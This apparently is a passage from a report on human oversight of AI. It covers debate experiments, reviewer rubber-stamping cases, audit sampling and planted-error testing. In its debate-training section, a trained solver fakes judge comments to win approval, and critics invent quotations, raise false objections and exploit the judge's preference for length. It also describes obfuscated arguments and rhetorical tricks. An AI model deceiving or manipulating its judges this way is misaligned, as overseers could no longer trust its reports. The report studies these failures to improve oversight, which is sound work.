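Debate helped partly by keeping people from abandoning right answers. People with mainstream views switched from a right answer to a wrong one in 8.6% of debates, compared with 22.9% of consultancy sessions. Their confidence was also more accurate after debate, as measured by the Brier score, which is the average squared gap between stated confidence and the outcome. Lower is better, and the score was 0.231 after debate and 0.335 after consultancy. Someone who always says "50%" scores 0.25, which is better than people did after hearing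 a single consultant.

However, few institutions would use a system that is wrong half the time. People were right in about 84% of sessions when the consultant argued for the truth, and in about 37% when it argued for a falsehood. (These figures combine results that Rahman and colleagues give separately.) If people reacted the same way to a more accurate consultant, they would do as well with one that was right 70% of the time as they did with debate. With one that was right 90% of the time, they would be right about 79% of the time, which is less often than if they simply agreed with it.

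Debate looks most useful where the system is often wrong or uncertain. Using it on every routine recommendation from an accurate system could make decisions worse, because in each debate a capable AI would argue for the wrong answer.

### Debates about unfamiliar science

Carro and colleagues wrote pairs of statements, one true and one false, about ten technologies, such as supersonic aircraft and 3D-printed organs. They tested the statements on people who knew little about these technologies. In one experiment, 92 people picked the statement they believed, read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, and picked again. Accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6%. In another, 80 people questioned a single consultant, and accuracy went from 51.3% to 48.8%.

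| | Debate (92 people) | Consultancy (80 people) |
|---|---|---|
| Changed from wrong to right | 19 | 16 |
| Changed from right to wrong | 4 | 18 |
| Average confidence before | 58 out of 100 | 57 out of 100 |
| Average confidence after | 68 out of 100 | 73 out of 100 |

The consultant misled slightly more people than it corrected, but it raised confidence more than debate did. If an institution surveyed its reviewers, they would probably say the consultant was very helpful.

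The gain from debate is real but easy to overstate. A final score of 57.6% is not impressive when guessing would score 50%. The debate group also started with more wrong answers to correct. The nine-point gap between the two groups' final scores could easily be due to chance, because the study's 507 participants were spread across five experiments and few took part in this one. Carro and colleagues also wrote the statements themselves, and no subject experts checked them.

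Their highest figure, 65.3%, comes from combining judges' votes. After the experiments, the researchers sorted 216 people into 72 groups of three who had read the same debate but never met as a group. A simple majority vote was right in 43.1% of groups before the debate and 62.5% after it. Weighting each vote by the voter's confidence raised these figures to 45.8% and 65.3%. After the debate, the two methods differed by only two groups, so weighting may not be worth the extra effort.

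In a separate experiment, people discussed the debate for three to ten minutes. Their accuracy did not improve, going from 63.0% before the discussion to 62.2% after it. Combining independent answers, however, seems to help, as it did when researchers averaged the intelligence analysts' estimates.

Results with AI judges were mixed. Debate raised the accuracy of OpenAI's GPT-5.2 from 84.8% to 90.4%. Claude Sonnet 4's accuracy fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, though the drop may have been due to chance. The accuracy of Gemma-3-4B, a small open model, fell from 72.3% to 47.5%. Carro and colleagues suggest that debate could help the stronger models only a little because they could already answer most of the questions correctly.

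The researchers also had AI judges discuss the debate in panels of seven, after giving some judges true background beliefs and others false ones. When all seven were the same model, judges in the minority were more likely to give up a right answer than a wrong one: well-informed judges did so 16.5% of the time, and misinformed judges 8.6%. In panels of different models, the pattern reversed, and the figures were 11.1% and 27.8%. The mixed panels also had different assigned personalities, so the choice of models may not fully explain the difference, but seven copies of one model are still a poor substitute for seven reviewers.

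### Rhetorical tricks and speaking order

Debate rewards whatever persuades the judge, and that may not be the truth. In a preregistered experiment, Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026), in *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, tested this with 369 people and four detective stories. Each person read one debate in which one AI system accused the real culprit and another accused an innocent suspect. The judges hadn't read the story. In most debates, the researchers had told one side to use one of four tricks:

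- anchoring, which tries to fix the judge's view early with the first piece of information;
- jargon that sounds expert but adds nothing;
- logical fallacies, such as attacking a distorted version of the opponent's argument;
- verbosity, or arguing at greater length.

Together, the tricks shifted verdicts by 8.6 percentage points towards the side that used them (95% confidence interval 2.9 to 14.2). The estimates for individual tricks ranged from 7 to 11 points, but none was statistically significant alone, so the experiment doesn't show which ones work. The experiment may also overstate the effect of an ordinary debater's style, because the researchers kept only debates in which the trick had swayed at least one of six AI judges.

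Only 30% of participants correctly identified which side was using a trick. Those who did were less likely to choose that side (48%, compared with 63% for everyone else). A warning might therefore help, but the experiment didn't test one.

Speaking order seemed to matter more than any trick. Judges were right 63% of the time when the side accusing the real culprit spoke first, and 41% when it spoke second. But the order was fixed for each story, so the two stories in which that side spoke first may have been easier. An institution can balance out any effect of order by showing half its judges the debate in the opposite order.

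### Arguments too long to expose

Even a judge who is immune to rhetoric needs the honest debater to find the flaw. In *Debate update* (2020), Barnes and Christiano described how this can fail and called it the obfuscated arguments problem.

Suppose a dishonest debater defends a faulty payroll program with an argument made up of 1,000 technical claims. One is false, but neither debater knows which. The judge has time to examine only one claim, so the honest debater has to guess, with a 1 in 1,000 chance of being right. The honest debater can say there must be a mistake somewhere, but a debater could say the same about a sound argument of the same length, so the judge learns little from it.

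The honest debater can't solve this by writing everything out. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* points out that an argument short enough for an AI system to follow may become impossibly long in a form that people can check. *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?* (2019) describes an easier trick, in which a debater makes plausible claims that take a long time to refute until the judge loses patience and goes with a first impression. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (2025) treats obfuscated arguments as the main way debate could give the wrong answer.

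Brown-Cohen and colleagues propose a different kind of debate to deal with the problem. It has two unequal roles, a prover and an estimator.

1. The prover divides its claim into smaller claims.
2. The estimator gives each smaller claim a probability of being true.
3. The prover picks one probability and says whether it is too high or too low.
4. They repeat this with the chosen claim until they reach one that a person can judge.

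The estimator no longer has to find the flaw. In the payroll case, it can give the 1,000 claims probabilities low enough to cast doubt on the whole program. The prover then has to show that a particular probability is wrong. If the prover doesn't know where the flaw is either, it can't do this reliably, and the estimator wins.

The drawback is that some sound arguments lose too. Suppose the program works only if all 1,000 claims are true, and the claims are independent. If the estimator gives each claim a probability of 99.9%, the chance that all are true is 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 37%. At 99.99% each, it is about 90%. Nobody can reliably tell 99.9% from 99.99%, yet the verdict depends on the difference. Brown-Cohen and colleagues therefore guarantee a win for an honest prover only if its argument is "stable", meaning that small changes in these probabilities don't much affect the conclusion.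 A prover could make its case more stable by using many overlapping tests of the program, so that no single test matters much.

Institutions are often right to reject an argument that nobody can check, although this will sometimes mean rejecting good advice. The method is still theoretical. The researchers have corrected an error in an earlier version of the main theorem. The proof also assumes that the person judges the final small claim correctly, which the detective stories give some reason to doubt.

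### Debaters that learn to exploit the judge

In most of these experiments, researchers asked ordinary chatbots to debate rather than training models to do so. Training a model to win debates might make it more honest or only better at fooling the judge, and an institution would want to know which before buying such a model.

Kenton and colleagues trained a Gemini model on difficult mathematics problems, using a weaker model without an answer key as the judge. When the Gemini model worked alone, it learned to deceive the judge, whose approval rose while the Gemini model's accuracy fell. Before training was a third complete, about 90% of its solutions contained text made to look like a comment from the judge or a critic.

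The researchers then added a critic and rewarded it for convincing the judge that the solution was wrong. Accuracy peaked at 74.7%, compared with 72.6% without the critic, and stayed near its peak instead of declining. Training on the correct answers produced 77.3% accuracy. Preventing the decline matters more than the two extra points, because someone without an answer key can't tell when to stop training.

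The critic also learned to exploit the judge. Without a word limit, its critiques grew longer and it won almost every time, because the judge favoured length. Limits of up to 150 words prevented this but left less room to explain a subtle error. When the researchers weakened the judge, the critic made up quotations and falsely claimed that the solver had misread the question. Telling the critic to be honest and to confirm correct solutions did not change what it learned. Kenton and colleagues expect such training to produce debaters that exploit the judge unless something restrains them. They report that in a similar 2026 experiment by Wells and colleagues, accuracy also rose while the critic won with spurious objections.

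Elasky and colleagues tested models that hadn't been trained to debate. A stronger model wrote a solution to a coding or logic problem, a critic agreed or disagreed with it, and a weaker model judged the solution. Adding the critic improved the judge's verdicts in three of five pairs of models. In those pairs, the critic was better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones, and the judge checked the critic's points. In the other two, the critic was no better at this than the judge, and the judge did less checking when there was a critic.

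This rule is plausible but not established, because it rests on only five pairs. It fits the evidence on human over-reliance, since reviewers can accept a confident objection without checking it, just as they can a confident recommendation.

A single critique gave nearly all the benefit, and further rounds of argument made no measurable difference. But in the Google DeepMind training runs, letting the solver reply to the critic helped a weak judge. Replies may matter more when critics have learned to bluff.

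### AI devil's advocates in meetings

An AI system can also raise objections during a group's own discussion. In *LLM Facilitation of Group Decision-Making*, Córdova, Chiang and colleagues (2026) gave 138 groups of three people a hiring decision. Each person had some information that the others lacked, and a group could identify the best candidate only by sharing it. A language model followed the chat in two-thirds of the groups, without being told which candidate was best. It summarised the discussion, prompted quiet members, and argued for an alternative when the group seemed to be agreeing too quickly.

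Groups without the model chose correctly 32.6% of the time (15 of 46), and groups with it 56.5% of the time (52 of 92). It made no difference to accuracy whether the model wrote to the whole group or to each member privately. The improvement is large, but the model provided summaries and prompts as well as playing devil's advocate, so it is unclear how much the devil's advocacy contributed. The summaries and prompts may account for most of the improvement.

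People have mixed feelings about AI devil's advocates. In *Conversational Agents as Catalysts for Critical Thinking* (2025), a junior group member felt less isolated when the AI also disagreed with the majority. Another saw no point in the extra effort if the decision would be the same. As with human devil's advocates, a group may also discount objections it knows are automatic.

### What an institution could adopt now

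The evidence favours starting with a single critic rather than a full debate. A critique costs less to run, gives the reviewer less to read, and provided most of the benefit in the tests with AI judges. Debate is worth trying on important cases where the system has low confidence or the reviewer can't read the whole file.

The critic should preferably come from a different developer than the system it criticises. Two copies of one model probably miss many of the same errors, and the panels of identical AI judges did worse than the mixed ones. No experiment described here tested whether critics from a different developer help human reviewers more than critics from the same one, so this is a sensible but untested precaution. The institution should also confirm that the critic spots errors in past cases better than the human reviewers do, because a weaker critic may only distract them.

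Like a human reviewer, an AI critic needs the original evidence, not just the system's summary of it. Otherwise it may invent objections to fill the gaps. In a debate, both sides need the full file and the same word limit.

When several people judge a case, each should write down an answer and how confident they are before they talk. The institution should count those first answers, even if the group later discusses what to do. Half the judges can read one side first, while the rest start with the other side.

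Finally, someone has to check each objection against the original documents before it counts for or against the recommendation. Reviewers could note on a simple form which page supports the objection and whether they have opened it. In the detective experiment, people who cited physical evidence when explaining their verdict were right 77% of the time, compared with 46% for those whose explanations didn't cite it. Careful people may just be more likely to mention evidence, but asking every reviewer to do so takes very little effort.

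## How much can people review, and how can an institution tell whether review works?

People can carefully review only a small share of what a busy AI system recommends. If an institution makes them review everything, they often rubber-stamp, approving recommendations without examining them closely enough that the result could have changed. It usually does better to review at length the recommendations that could do the most harm and check a random sample of the rest. To test whether review works, it can plant known errors and count how many its reviewers catch.

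### Four reported cases of rubber-stamping

Rubber-stamping doesn't require AI. Three of the systems below apply simple rules that people wrote. Only the last, an Israeli targeting system, reportedly learned from data.

Cigna, one of the largest American health insurers, uses a program called PxDx to check claims for routine tests and procedures. The program checks whether the patient's diagnosis is on Cigna's list of accepted reasons for the test or procedure. If it isn't, a Cigna doctor signs the refusal. ProPublica and The Capitol Forum reported in 2023 that doctors signed these refusals in batches without opening the patients' files. Over two months in 2022, they refused more than 300,000 claims, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each, or about 100 hours in total. At four minutes per claim, the work would have taken 20,000 hours.

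Cigna says the reporting is riddled with errors. It describes PxDx as sorting technology that uses no algorithms or AI and covers about 50 low-cost tests and procedures. It says that patients have already had the treatment, that their doctors can resubmit a claim with another code, and that its medical directors do review the mismatches. It also says that 94% of the claims checked this way are paid automatically. The complaint is about how doctors examine the other 6%, which that figure doesn't address.

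Patients have sued Cigna, and in March 2025 a federal judge let a claim for breach of fiduciary duty proceed but dismissed some others, according to MLex's *Cigna must face trimmed US case over use of AI* (2025). Courthouse News notes that a ruling at this stage doesn't decide the merits. The two sides were still gathering evidence in August 2026, according to their *Joint Stipulation* (2026), and an earlier order had set the trial for November 2027.

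Cigna's doctors also had little time for cases they considered one by one. Dashboards from early 2022 listed four minutes for a request to approve expensive treatment in advance, according to a later ProPublica article republished by the campaign group PNHP. Debbie Day, a former medical director, recalled colleagues telling her they couldn't do a good job in that time. She also alleged that speed affected raises and bonuses. Cigna replied that it didn't use the scores to track individual doctors, according to Managed Healthcare Executive.

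In Poland, job centres used a scoring formula from 2014 to 2019 to sort unemployed people into three groups with different access to training and other help. The formula added up points for the answers to 24 questions. Clerks could reject the result, but early statistics cited in AlgorithmWatch's *Poland* show that they did so in just under 1 in 100 cases. Most lacked the time to consider decisions in detail, and they feared trouble with supervisors if someone later questioned a decision. Sztandar-Sztanderska and Mazur (2025), in *Politics and algorithmic articulation of law*, put corrections below 4% and add that clerks had to justify their choice only when it differed from the formula's.

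A clerk would have struggled to show that a result was wrong. The law required job centres to match help to each person's needs, but the labour ministry had tuned the formula to put about 60% of people in the middle group and 20% in each of the others. The ministry said the formula was only advisory and staff made the final choice. It kept the scoring secret, arguing that people would otherwise manipulate their answers. In the government's own evaluation, 44% of job centres called the profiling useless in their daily work. The government decided to scrap the profiling after the constitutional court ruled against it on data protection grounds.

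The British Home Office has a tool called Identify and Prioritise Immigration Cases (IPIC), which recommends what staff should consider doing next in a case. Privacy International's *Automating the hostile environment* reports that officials have to explain why they reject a recommendation but not why they accept one, and that they have longer to change a rejection than an acceptance. According to Computer Weekly, the campaign group complained to the data protection regulator in August 2025 about what it calls "design nudges".

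Privacy International describes IPIC as AI. The Home Office says the tool applies business rules and is "not trained", according to the ICO's *Decision notice* (2024), a ruling by the Information Commissioner on a request for documents. The Home Office also says it encourages staff to reject unsuitable recommendations and sets no targets for accepting or rejecting them. Accepting a recommendation doesn't trigger the action, because a member of staff still has to enter the action in another system. The Commissioner accepted this account, but he was deciding what the Home Office could keep secret, so he didn't need to test whether staff catch mistakes.

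When officials explain why they rejected a recommendation, they help the people who maintain the tool to correct it. But requiring an explanation only for rejections makes it easier for an official with a backlog to agree. The Home Office could remove that advantage by asking for an equally short reason either way. Kasneci and Kasneci recommend that people who oversee important decisions write the justification in their own words.

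In April 2024 the journalist Yuval Abraham reported in +972 Magazine that the Israeli army had used a machine-learning system called Lavender to mark as many as 37,000 Palestinians in Gaza as suspected militants. His sources were six unnamed Israeli intelligence officers. One said he spent about 20 seconds on each target before authorising a strike, mainly to confirm that the target was a man. According to the officers, the army had checked several hundred of Lavender's selections by hand, found about 90% correct, and then approved the system for wide use. If that rate held for the whole list, up to about 3,700 people were marked by mistake.

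The army denied using AI to identify militants. It described the system as a database for cross-referencing intelligence and said analysts must examine each target independently.

These reports show how little people may examine a case when an institution wants speed. They don't show how many errors the reviewers missed, and a refusal that took 1.2 seconds may still have been correct. Laziness explains little of the pattern. *How Context Matters*, a study of the Polish clerks, finds that policy, organisation, professional norms and technology all shaped how the clerks oversaw the formula.

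### Why rare errors are easier to miss

Even reviewers with enough time tend to miss more errors when errors are rare. Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005), in *Rare items often missed in visual searches*, asked people to look for tools in cluttered images. People missed 7% of the tools when half of the images contained one, 16% when one image in ten did, and 30% when one in 100 did. Psychologists call this the prevalence effect. People who seldom find anything stop searching sooner and become less willing to report a sighting they are unsure of.

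The effect also appears among professionals. Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013) added 50 mammograms that showed cancer and 50 that didn't to the normal work of a hospital's breast screening service over several months. Radiologists missed 30% of the cancers. When radiologists read the same images in a session where half showed cancer, they missed 12%.

Some of these misses may be slips of habit. Fleck and Mitroff (2007) found that people missed far fewer rare targets if they could take back their last answer, although later experiments with harder images still found a prevalence effect. Letting reviewers reopen a case is therefore an easy precaution. The Home Office tool reportedly gives officials less time to undo an acceptance, the decision where this kind of slip would occur.

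So a more accurate AI system can make its remaining errors harder to catch. Suppose that reviewers behave like the people in the 2005 experiment, and that a system improves from 10% wrong to 1% wrong. Out of 10,000 recommendations, errors fall from 1,000 to 100, but the number that reviewers miss falls only from 160 to 30. The institution is still much better off with the better system, but its reviewers are a weaker safeguard, catching 70% of errors instead of 84%. These exact figures probably won't carry over from pictures to written recommendations, where a reviewer has to follow an argument instead of spotting an object.

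People's reliance on a system can also grow faster than the evidence justifies, a widening gap that Kasneci and Kasneci call "calibration debt". Each satisfactory result makes people rely on the system a little more, and severe failures may be too rare to correct this overreliance.

### When does it pay to review everything?

Suppose an AI system makes 10,000 recommendations and 2% of them, or 200, are wrong. Reviewers catch 70% of the wrong ones and mistakenly reject 5% of the other 9,800. They catch 140 errors, miss 60, and reject 490 sound recommendations, so review increases the institution's mistakes from 200 to 550.

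That may still be a good bargain if errors do much more damage than false rejections. Six quantities decide it, apart from the number of cases:

- *p*, the share of recommendations that are wrong;
- *s*, the share of wrong recommendations that reviewers catch;
- *f*, the share of sound recommendations that reviewers reject;
- *L*, the loss from acting on a wrong recommendation;
- *C*, the cost of rejecting a sound one;
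- *R*, the cost of reviewing one recommendation.

The average benefit of reviewing a recommendation is *psL*, because a review prevents a loss only when the recommendation is wrong and the reviewer catches it. The average cost is the reviewer's time plus the damage from false rejections. Review therefore pays when:

*psL* > (1 − *p*)*fC* + *R*

For the 10,000 recommendations, this means 140*L* must exceed 490*C* + 10,000*R*. Dividing by 140 gives *L* > 3.5*C* + 71*R*. Even if review cost nothing, an error would have to cost more than three and a half times as much as a false rejection.

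In this invented example, a reviewer costs £60 an hour, so a four-minute review costs £4, and a false rejection costs £50. The table shows how large the loss from an error must be for review to be worth its cost as the AI system improves. It assumes that reviewers still catch 70% of errors, which is optimistic because of the prevalence effect.

| Wrong recommendations | Errors caught in 10,000 | Sound ones rejected | Review pays if an error costs more than |
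|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 700 | 450 | £89 |
| 2% | 140 | 490 | £461 |
| 0.2% | 14 | 499 | £4,639 |

An institution can improve these figures by treating a rejection as a request for a second look, which makes *C* much smaller.

Time also limits how much people can review. Court staff in Los Angeles spend roughly four minutes on a default judgment. At that rate, 10,000 reviews take 667 hours. At thirty minutes each, they take 5,000 hours. If the system produces 10,000 recommendations a month and a full-time reviewer works about 133 hours a month, the institution needs five reviewers for four-minute reviews and about 38 for thirty-minute reviews.

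Longer reviews may be better, but their benefits have to justify the cost of the extra time. Suppose reviewers given thirty minutes catch 90% of errors and wrongly reject only 2% of sound recommendations. Compared with four-minute reviews, they catch 40 more errors and make 294 fewer false rejections. The extra time costs £260,000 and the avoided rejections save £14,700, so each additional error caught costs about £6,100. That would be far too much to spend on a disputed £350 blood test, but well worth spending to prevent a leg from being wrongly amputated.

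The calculation also depends on whose losses count. Alan Muney, the former Cigna executive whose team created PxDx, told ProPublica that insurers used to pay many small claims because reviewing them cost more than paying. PxDx made refusal cheap. In 2014 Cigna considered adding a nerve test to the list, and estimated that it would refuse more than 17,800 claims a year and save about $2.4 million. That is about $135 per refusal, while former executives said that processing a refusal in the usual way could cost a few hundred dollars. A proper review of each claim would have used up the savings. The refusals made sense for whoever was paying the claims because some of the cost of a wrong one fell on patients and their doctors. (Cigna says that the savings go to its clients and that most patients whose claims it refuses through PxDx pay nothing extra.)

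When review costs more than the decision is worth, an institution has to choose a default outcome for the cases it doesn't review. Cigna's earlier default was to pay for the nerve test without looking at the file. A doctor's signature on a batch of refusals adds little protection, and it may lead patients to believe that a doctor considered their case.

### Reviewing by stakes, and sampling the rest

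If an institution can't review everything well, it can sort recommendations by how much harm a mistake would do and how hard it would be to reverse. For AI systems that take actions, Kasneci and Kasneci similarly propose automating low-risk actions, requiring a person to confirm medium-risk ones after seeing the evidence, and verifying high-risk ones independently. Here is an invented division of the 10,000 recommendations.

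| Stakes | Recommendations | Review | Hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous or hard to undo | 200 | All, for 30 minutes each | 100 |
| Serious but reversible | 1,800 | All, for 10 minutes each | 300 |
| Minor | 8,000 | A random 300, for 30 minutes each | 150 |

The total is 550 hours. Spending four minutes on every recommendation would take longer and give the most dangerous cases only a seventh as much time. The institution should assign each recommendation to a tier based on the action it proposes. If it used only the AI system's stated confidence, a confident mistake about something dangerous would get the least attention.

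Most errors in the bottom tier still go through. If 2% of the 8,000 minor recommendations are wrong, that is 160 errors, and a random sample of 300 will contain about six of them. Sampling measures the error rate but prevents few errors, so the institution needs an easy way for people to get a minor decision reversed. It also has to act on the error rate it finds. According to the officers, the army checked a sample of Lavender's selections, found that one in ten was wrong, and used the system anyway.

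Suppose a sample of 300 recommendations contains no errors. If the true error rate were 1%, the probability of this result would be 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%, so the 95% upper bound on the error rate is about 1%. When a sample contains no errors, this bound is roughly three divided by the number of cases checked. An error rate of 1% would still mean 80 errors among 8,000 recommendations.

The bound also depends on the people who check the sample finding every error in it. If they find only 70%, the clean sample is compatible with an error rate of about 1.4%. This is a reason to spend longer on sampled cases than on ordinary ones and to have a second person check them. The sample also has to be random. If the team that runs the system picks the cases, or if staff know in advance which ones an auditor will read, the result is weak evidence about the rest.

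A sample with no errors is weakest as evidence about rare disasters. Suppose that one recommendation in 10,000 would cause a loss of £5 million. A random sample of 300 would contain no such case about 97% of the time. But the average loss is £500 per recommendation, so a thirty-minute review that costs £30 and catches 70% of these cases would be well worth doing every time. The institution would need about 30,000 cases without a disaster to show by sampling that the rate is below one in 10,000, and checking them at thirty minutes each would take 15,000 hours. If the supplier updated the model halfway through, the earlier cases might no longer count.

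The institution therefore has to decide which recommendations could be disastrous by thinking about what they would do, before it has any record of failures. It will sometimes put a dangerous recommendation in the wrong tier, so a red team could usefully spend a day looking for "minor" recommendations that would do great harm if they were wrong.

### Why the override rate proves little

Many organisations judge their reviewers by how often they override the system, because the number is easy to collect. In the example of 10,000 recommendations, reviewers reject 630 (6.3%) and catch 140 errors. A reviewer who rejected 6.3% of cases at random would have the same override rate but catch about 13 errors.

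A very low override rate is also ambiguous, since even a perfect reviewer will seldom override a very good system. The Polish rate of under 1% looks damning mainly because there is other evidence that clerks had no time and feared their supervisors. That rate also misses some of the clerks' influence. Sztandar-Sztanderska and Mazur report that some clerks chose questionnaire entries that would make the formula give the answer they wanted, so they had nothing to override.

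The rejection rate is still useful as a warning sign. If an institution assigns cases at random and one reviewer rejects 0.1% while colleagues reject 6%, someone should find out why. The Home Office is right not to set a target for the rate, because staff can meet any target without reading a file, and the rate would then stop being a useful warning.

### Planting known errors

To learn what share of errors reviewers catch, an institution needs cases where it already knows the answer. Airports create such cases with threat image projection, software that occasionally inserts a picture of a gun or a bomb into the X-ray image of a passenger's bag. Screeners learn at once that it was a test, whether they flag the picture or miss it. Supervisors can continuously measure detection, and screeners see many more weapons than they would in real passengers' bags.

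An institution could do the same with AI recommendations.

1. Staff outside the review team collect past recommendations that turned out to be wrong, and change names and dates so that nobody recognises them.
2. They add a similar number of past recommendations that turned out to be right. Otherwise a reviewer who rejected everything would get a perfect score.
3. Software mixes both kinds into the ordinary queue, in the usual format and with the usual supporting documents.
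4. After the reviewer decides, the software removes the case before anyone can act on it, and tells the reviewer the right answer.

If reviewers catch 35 of 50 seeded errors, the estimated catch rate is 70%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 56% to 81%. That is precise enough to distinguish a working review process from a formality. With 200 seeded errors and the same catch rate, the interval would narrow to about 63% to 76%. Fifty errors are far too few to rank individual reviewers. If ten reviewers each see five errors and one reviewer catches four, that reviewer's true catch rate could plausibly be anywhere from 38% to 96%.

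The institution can also use the result to estimate how many real errors reviewers miss, which it can't learn from the override rate. Suppose that reviewers caught 140 real errors over the same period. If that was 70% of the total, there were 200 errors and reviewers missed 60. Using the ends of the interval instead of 70% gives a range of 33 to 109 missed errors.

Seeding may improve review as well as measure it, because it makes errors less rare. If 200 of 10,000 recommendations are already wrong, adding 50 errors makes them only about a quarter more common. If only ten are wrong, it makes errors about six times as common, which should keep reviewers more alert. If it does, the measured catch rate holds only while the seeding continues, and an institution that plants errors for a month and then stops will probably overestimate how well its staff do afterwards.

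### Objections to planted errors

Planted errors may be unlike real ones. Staff who invent errors will tend to produce obvious ones, such as a wrong date or a missing signature, which will make reviewers look better than they are. Past errors are more realistic, but the institution knows about them only because someone noticed, so they too are probably easier to catch than average. The institution can test its planted errors by mixing them with real ones and asking experienced staff which are which. If staff can tell, the planted errors should be made more realistic.

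Some dangers are also difficult to plant. In 2015 ABC News reported that undercover investigators had got mock explosives or banned weapons past American airport screeners in 67 of 70 attempts. In one attempt, the investigator had taped a fake bomb to his back. Software that adds pictures to X-rays of bags can't test whether a screener will find a bomb on someone's body. Similarly, an institution that seeds only factual mistakes doesn't learn whether reviewers notice a missing document or a badly framed question. Separate red team exercises can cover some of these gaps.

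Staff may resent the practice. Reviewers who think management is trying to trap them may reject anything unusual or warn one another about the tests. Others may mistake a real emergency for a drill. An institution can reduce this resentment by announcing the practice in advance, telling reviewers the answer immediately after each test, and using the results to change workloads and software instead of pay. These steps won't satisfy everyone. Some managers will also be tempted to use individual scores anyway, even though the scores are unreliable.

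If the software fails to remove a planted case, a hospital might also cancel a real patient's operation because of an invented scan. Planted cases should therefore never use a real person's identity, and for urgent decisions it may be safer to test reviewers in a separate session. The drawback is that people perform better when they know errors are common, as with the radiologists who missed 12% of cancers in such a session and 30% at work.

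Finally, seeding takes time from real work. Reviewing fifty seeded errors and fifty sound cases at thirty minutes each takes 50 hours, or 1% of the 5,000 hours needed to review 10,000 recommendations at that length. That is a small amount of time to spend finding out whether the rest of the review achieves anything.

### Comparing reviewers with the alternatives

A good catch rate doesn't prove that review improves decisions, since reviewers also reject sound recommendations. An institution can test this by randomly assigning similar cases to three procedures: the AI system decides alone, people decide without seeing its recommendation, or people review the recommendation as usual. Independent experts then judge the decisions without knowing which procedure produced them. For dangerous decisions, the institution can run the test on closed cases so that none of the test decisions take effect.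 If the system alone does best, the institution should improve the review or limit it to the cases where people help.

This comparison needs many cases when errors are rare. To have an 80% chance of detecting that review cuts the share of bad decisions from 2% to 1%, the institution needs about 2,300 cases in each group. Testing with seeded errors takes far fewer cases because every seeded case contains an error to catch. A sensible institution might run the full comparison once, before it adopts the procedure, then use seeding to check that reviewers haven't got worse.

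An institution can also check its decisions against later events, such as loan defaults and diagnoses that turn out to be wrong. But it often can't see what would have happened if it had decided differently. A bank that refuses a loan, for example, never learns whether the applicant would have repaid it. Where the stakes are low, the bank can approve a few randomly chosen applicants whom it would normally refuse and see whether they repay.

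Appeals are an even more selective source. Cigna estimated that only 5% of people would appeal a PxDx refusal, according to ProPublica. Nick van Terheyden, a doctor, appealed after Cigna refused to pay for a $350 blood test that had confirmed he lacked vitamin D. A second Cigna doctor upheld the refusal, partly because he had no earlier record of a deficiency. An outside reviewer overturned it seven months after the test. An insurer that counted successful appeals would find the errors made against patients with van Terheyden's knowledge and persistence. To find errors made against other patients, it would have to send the outside reviewer a random sample of the refusals that nobody appealed.

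## Can people review an AI that knows more or argues better than they do?

People can often review work they couldn't have done themselves, as long as it contains claims they can test or steps they can check. They do much worse when they have to judge mainly by how good the argument sounds. So people can sometimes review an AI system that knows more than they do, but there is little evidence that they would notice a serious mistake in a plan or concept.

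### Is checking easier than producing?

In Fok and Weld's maze, tracing a path takes seconds, much less time than finding one. Programmers run tests on code they could not have written, and a mathematician may need only a week to follow a proof that took a colleague years. If most AI recommendations are also easier to check than to produce, reviewers can catch the system's mistakes even if they are less capable than it is.

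Sceptics reply that these cases are unusually convenient. Suppose an AI system recommends merging two hospitals' emergency departments, and the plan would fail because ambulances from one valley would arrive too late in winter. Every sentence in the plan may be true, so to find the flaw, a reviewer has to think of winter ambulance times from that valley unprompted, which is much of the work of planning the merger.

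Joe Carlsmith's *Can we safely automate alignment research?* (2025) takes a position between these views. Alignment research aims to make AI systems behave as people intend, and AI developers hope to hand most of it over to AI systems. Carlsmith is most optimistic about automating research that people can evaluate through experiments or formal methods. He calls the rest "conceptual", and would use a great deal of the checkable research to help automate conceptual research safely.

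In the discussion under *Can we safely automate alignment research* on the forum LessWrong, he adds that human evaluation has a decent record in sciences such as biology and physics, or at least a better one than in philosophy and futurism. Scientists still have to notice when an experiment measures the wrong thing, but further experiments can help them notice.

Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, including Geoffrey Irving, who helped invent AI debate, are more pessimistic. In *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026), they argue that alignment research involves many "fuzzy tasks", which lack clear criteria and which people misjudge in systematic ways. AI systems could therefore produce a compelling but badly wrong safety assessment without trying to deceive anyone. Extra reviewers would help little if they all misjudged the work in the same way. Someone could also combine correct pieces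 of research into an overconfident conclusion.

Both sides accept that some work is hard to judge. They disagree about how much of the important work is hard to judge, and about whether checking the rest can make up for it.

One experiment gives a rough measure of how often experts disagree on such judgements. In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) asked experienced researchers which of two AI safety research proposals was better. The researchers discussed their disagreements and could revise their scores, and only judgements they felt strongly about were kept. Even so, the estimated agreement between researchers was 77%, compared with 50% expected by chance. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 agreed with them 60% of the time. If confident experts disagree about nearly one pair in four, one expert's approval of a proposal is fairly weak evidence that it is good.

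### How experts judged AI proofs

Mathematics should be the optimists' best case. In February 2026 a group of mathematicians published *First Proof* (2026), ten questions from their own research, with the answers encrypted. The Sociable reports that public AI models confidently offered proofs for all ten, but only two passed expert review. Companies' own systems did better. Shurui Liu (2026) reports in *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* that experts judged about five of the solutions from an internal OpenAI model correct, and that a majority of assessors accepted six from Google DeepMind's Aletheia.

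The wrong proofs were often hard to dismiss. Harvard FAS, the university's arts and sciences faculty, reports that the organisers found some solutions nearly impossible to vet. In Scientific American's *As AI keeps improving, mathematicians struggle to foretell their own future*, the mathematician Daniel Litt describes two common problems in which a model cites a published result as if it were stronger than it is, or makes a crucial mistake that is hard to spot in a tedious calculation. *Evaluating Research-Level Math Proofs via Strict Step-Level Verification* (2026) examines an Aletheia answer that contained two proofs. The first had a well-hidden fatal error, and the second depended on the first, so it did not independently confirm the result.

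In June, Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues ran four AI systems themselves on a second batch of ten problems and recruited 30 experts to referee the results (*First Proof Second Batch*, 2026). Two or three referees read each of the 39 solutions without knowing which system had written it. Between them, the systems solved seven of the ten problems, counting solutions that needed minor corrections.

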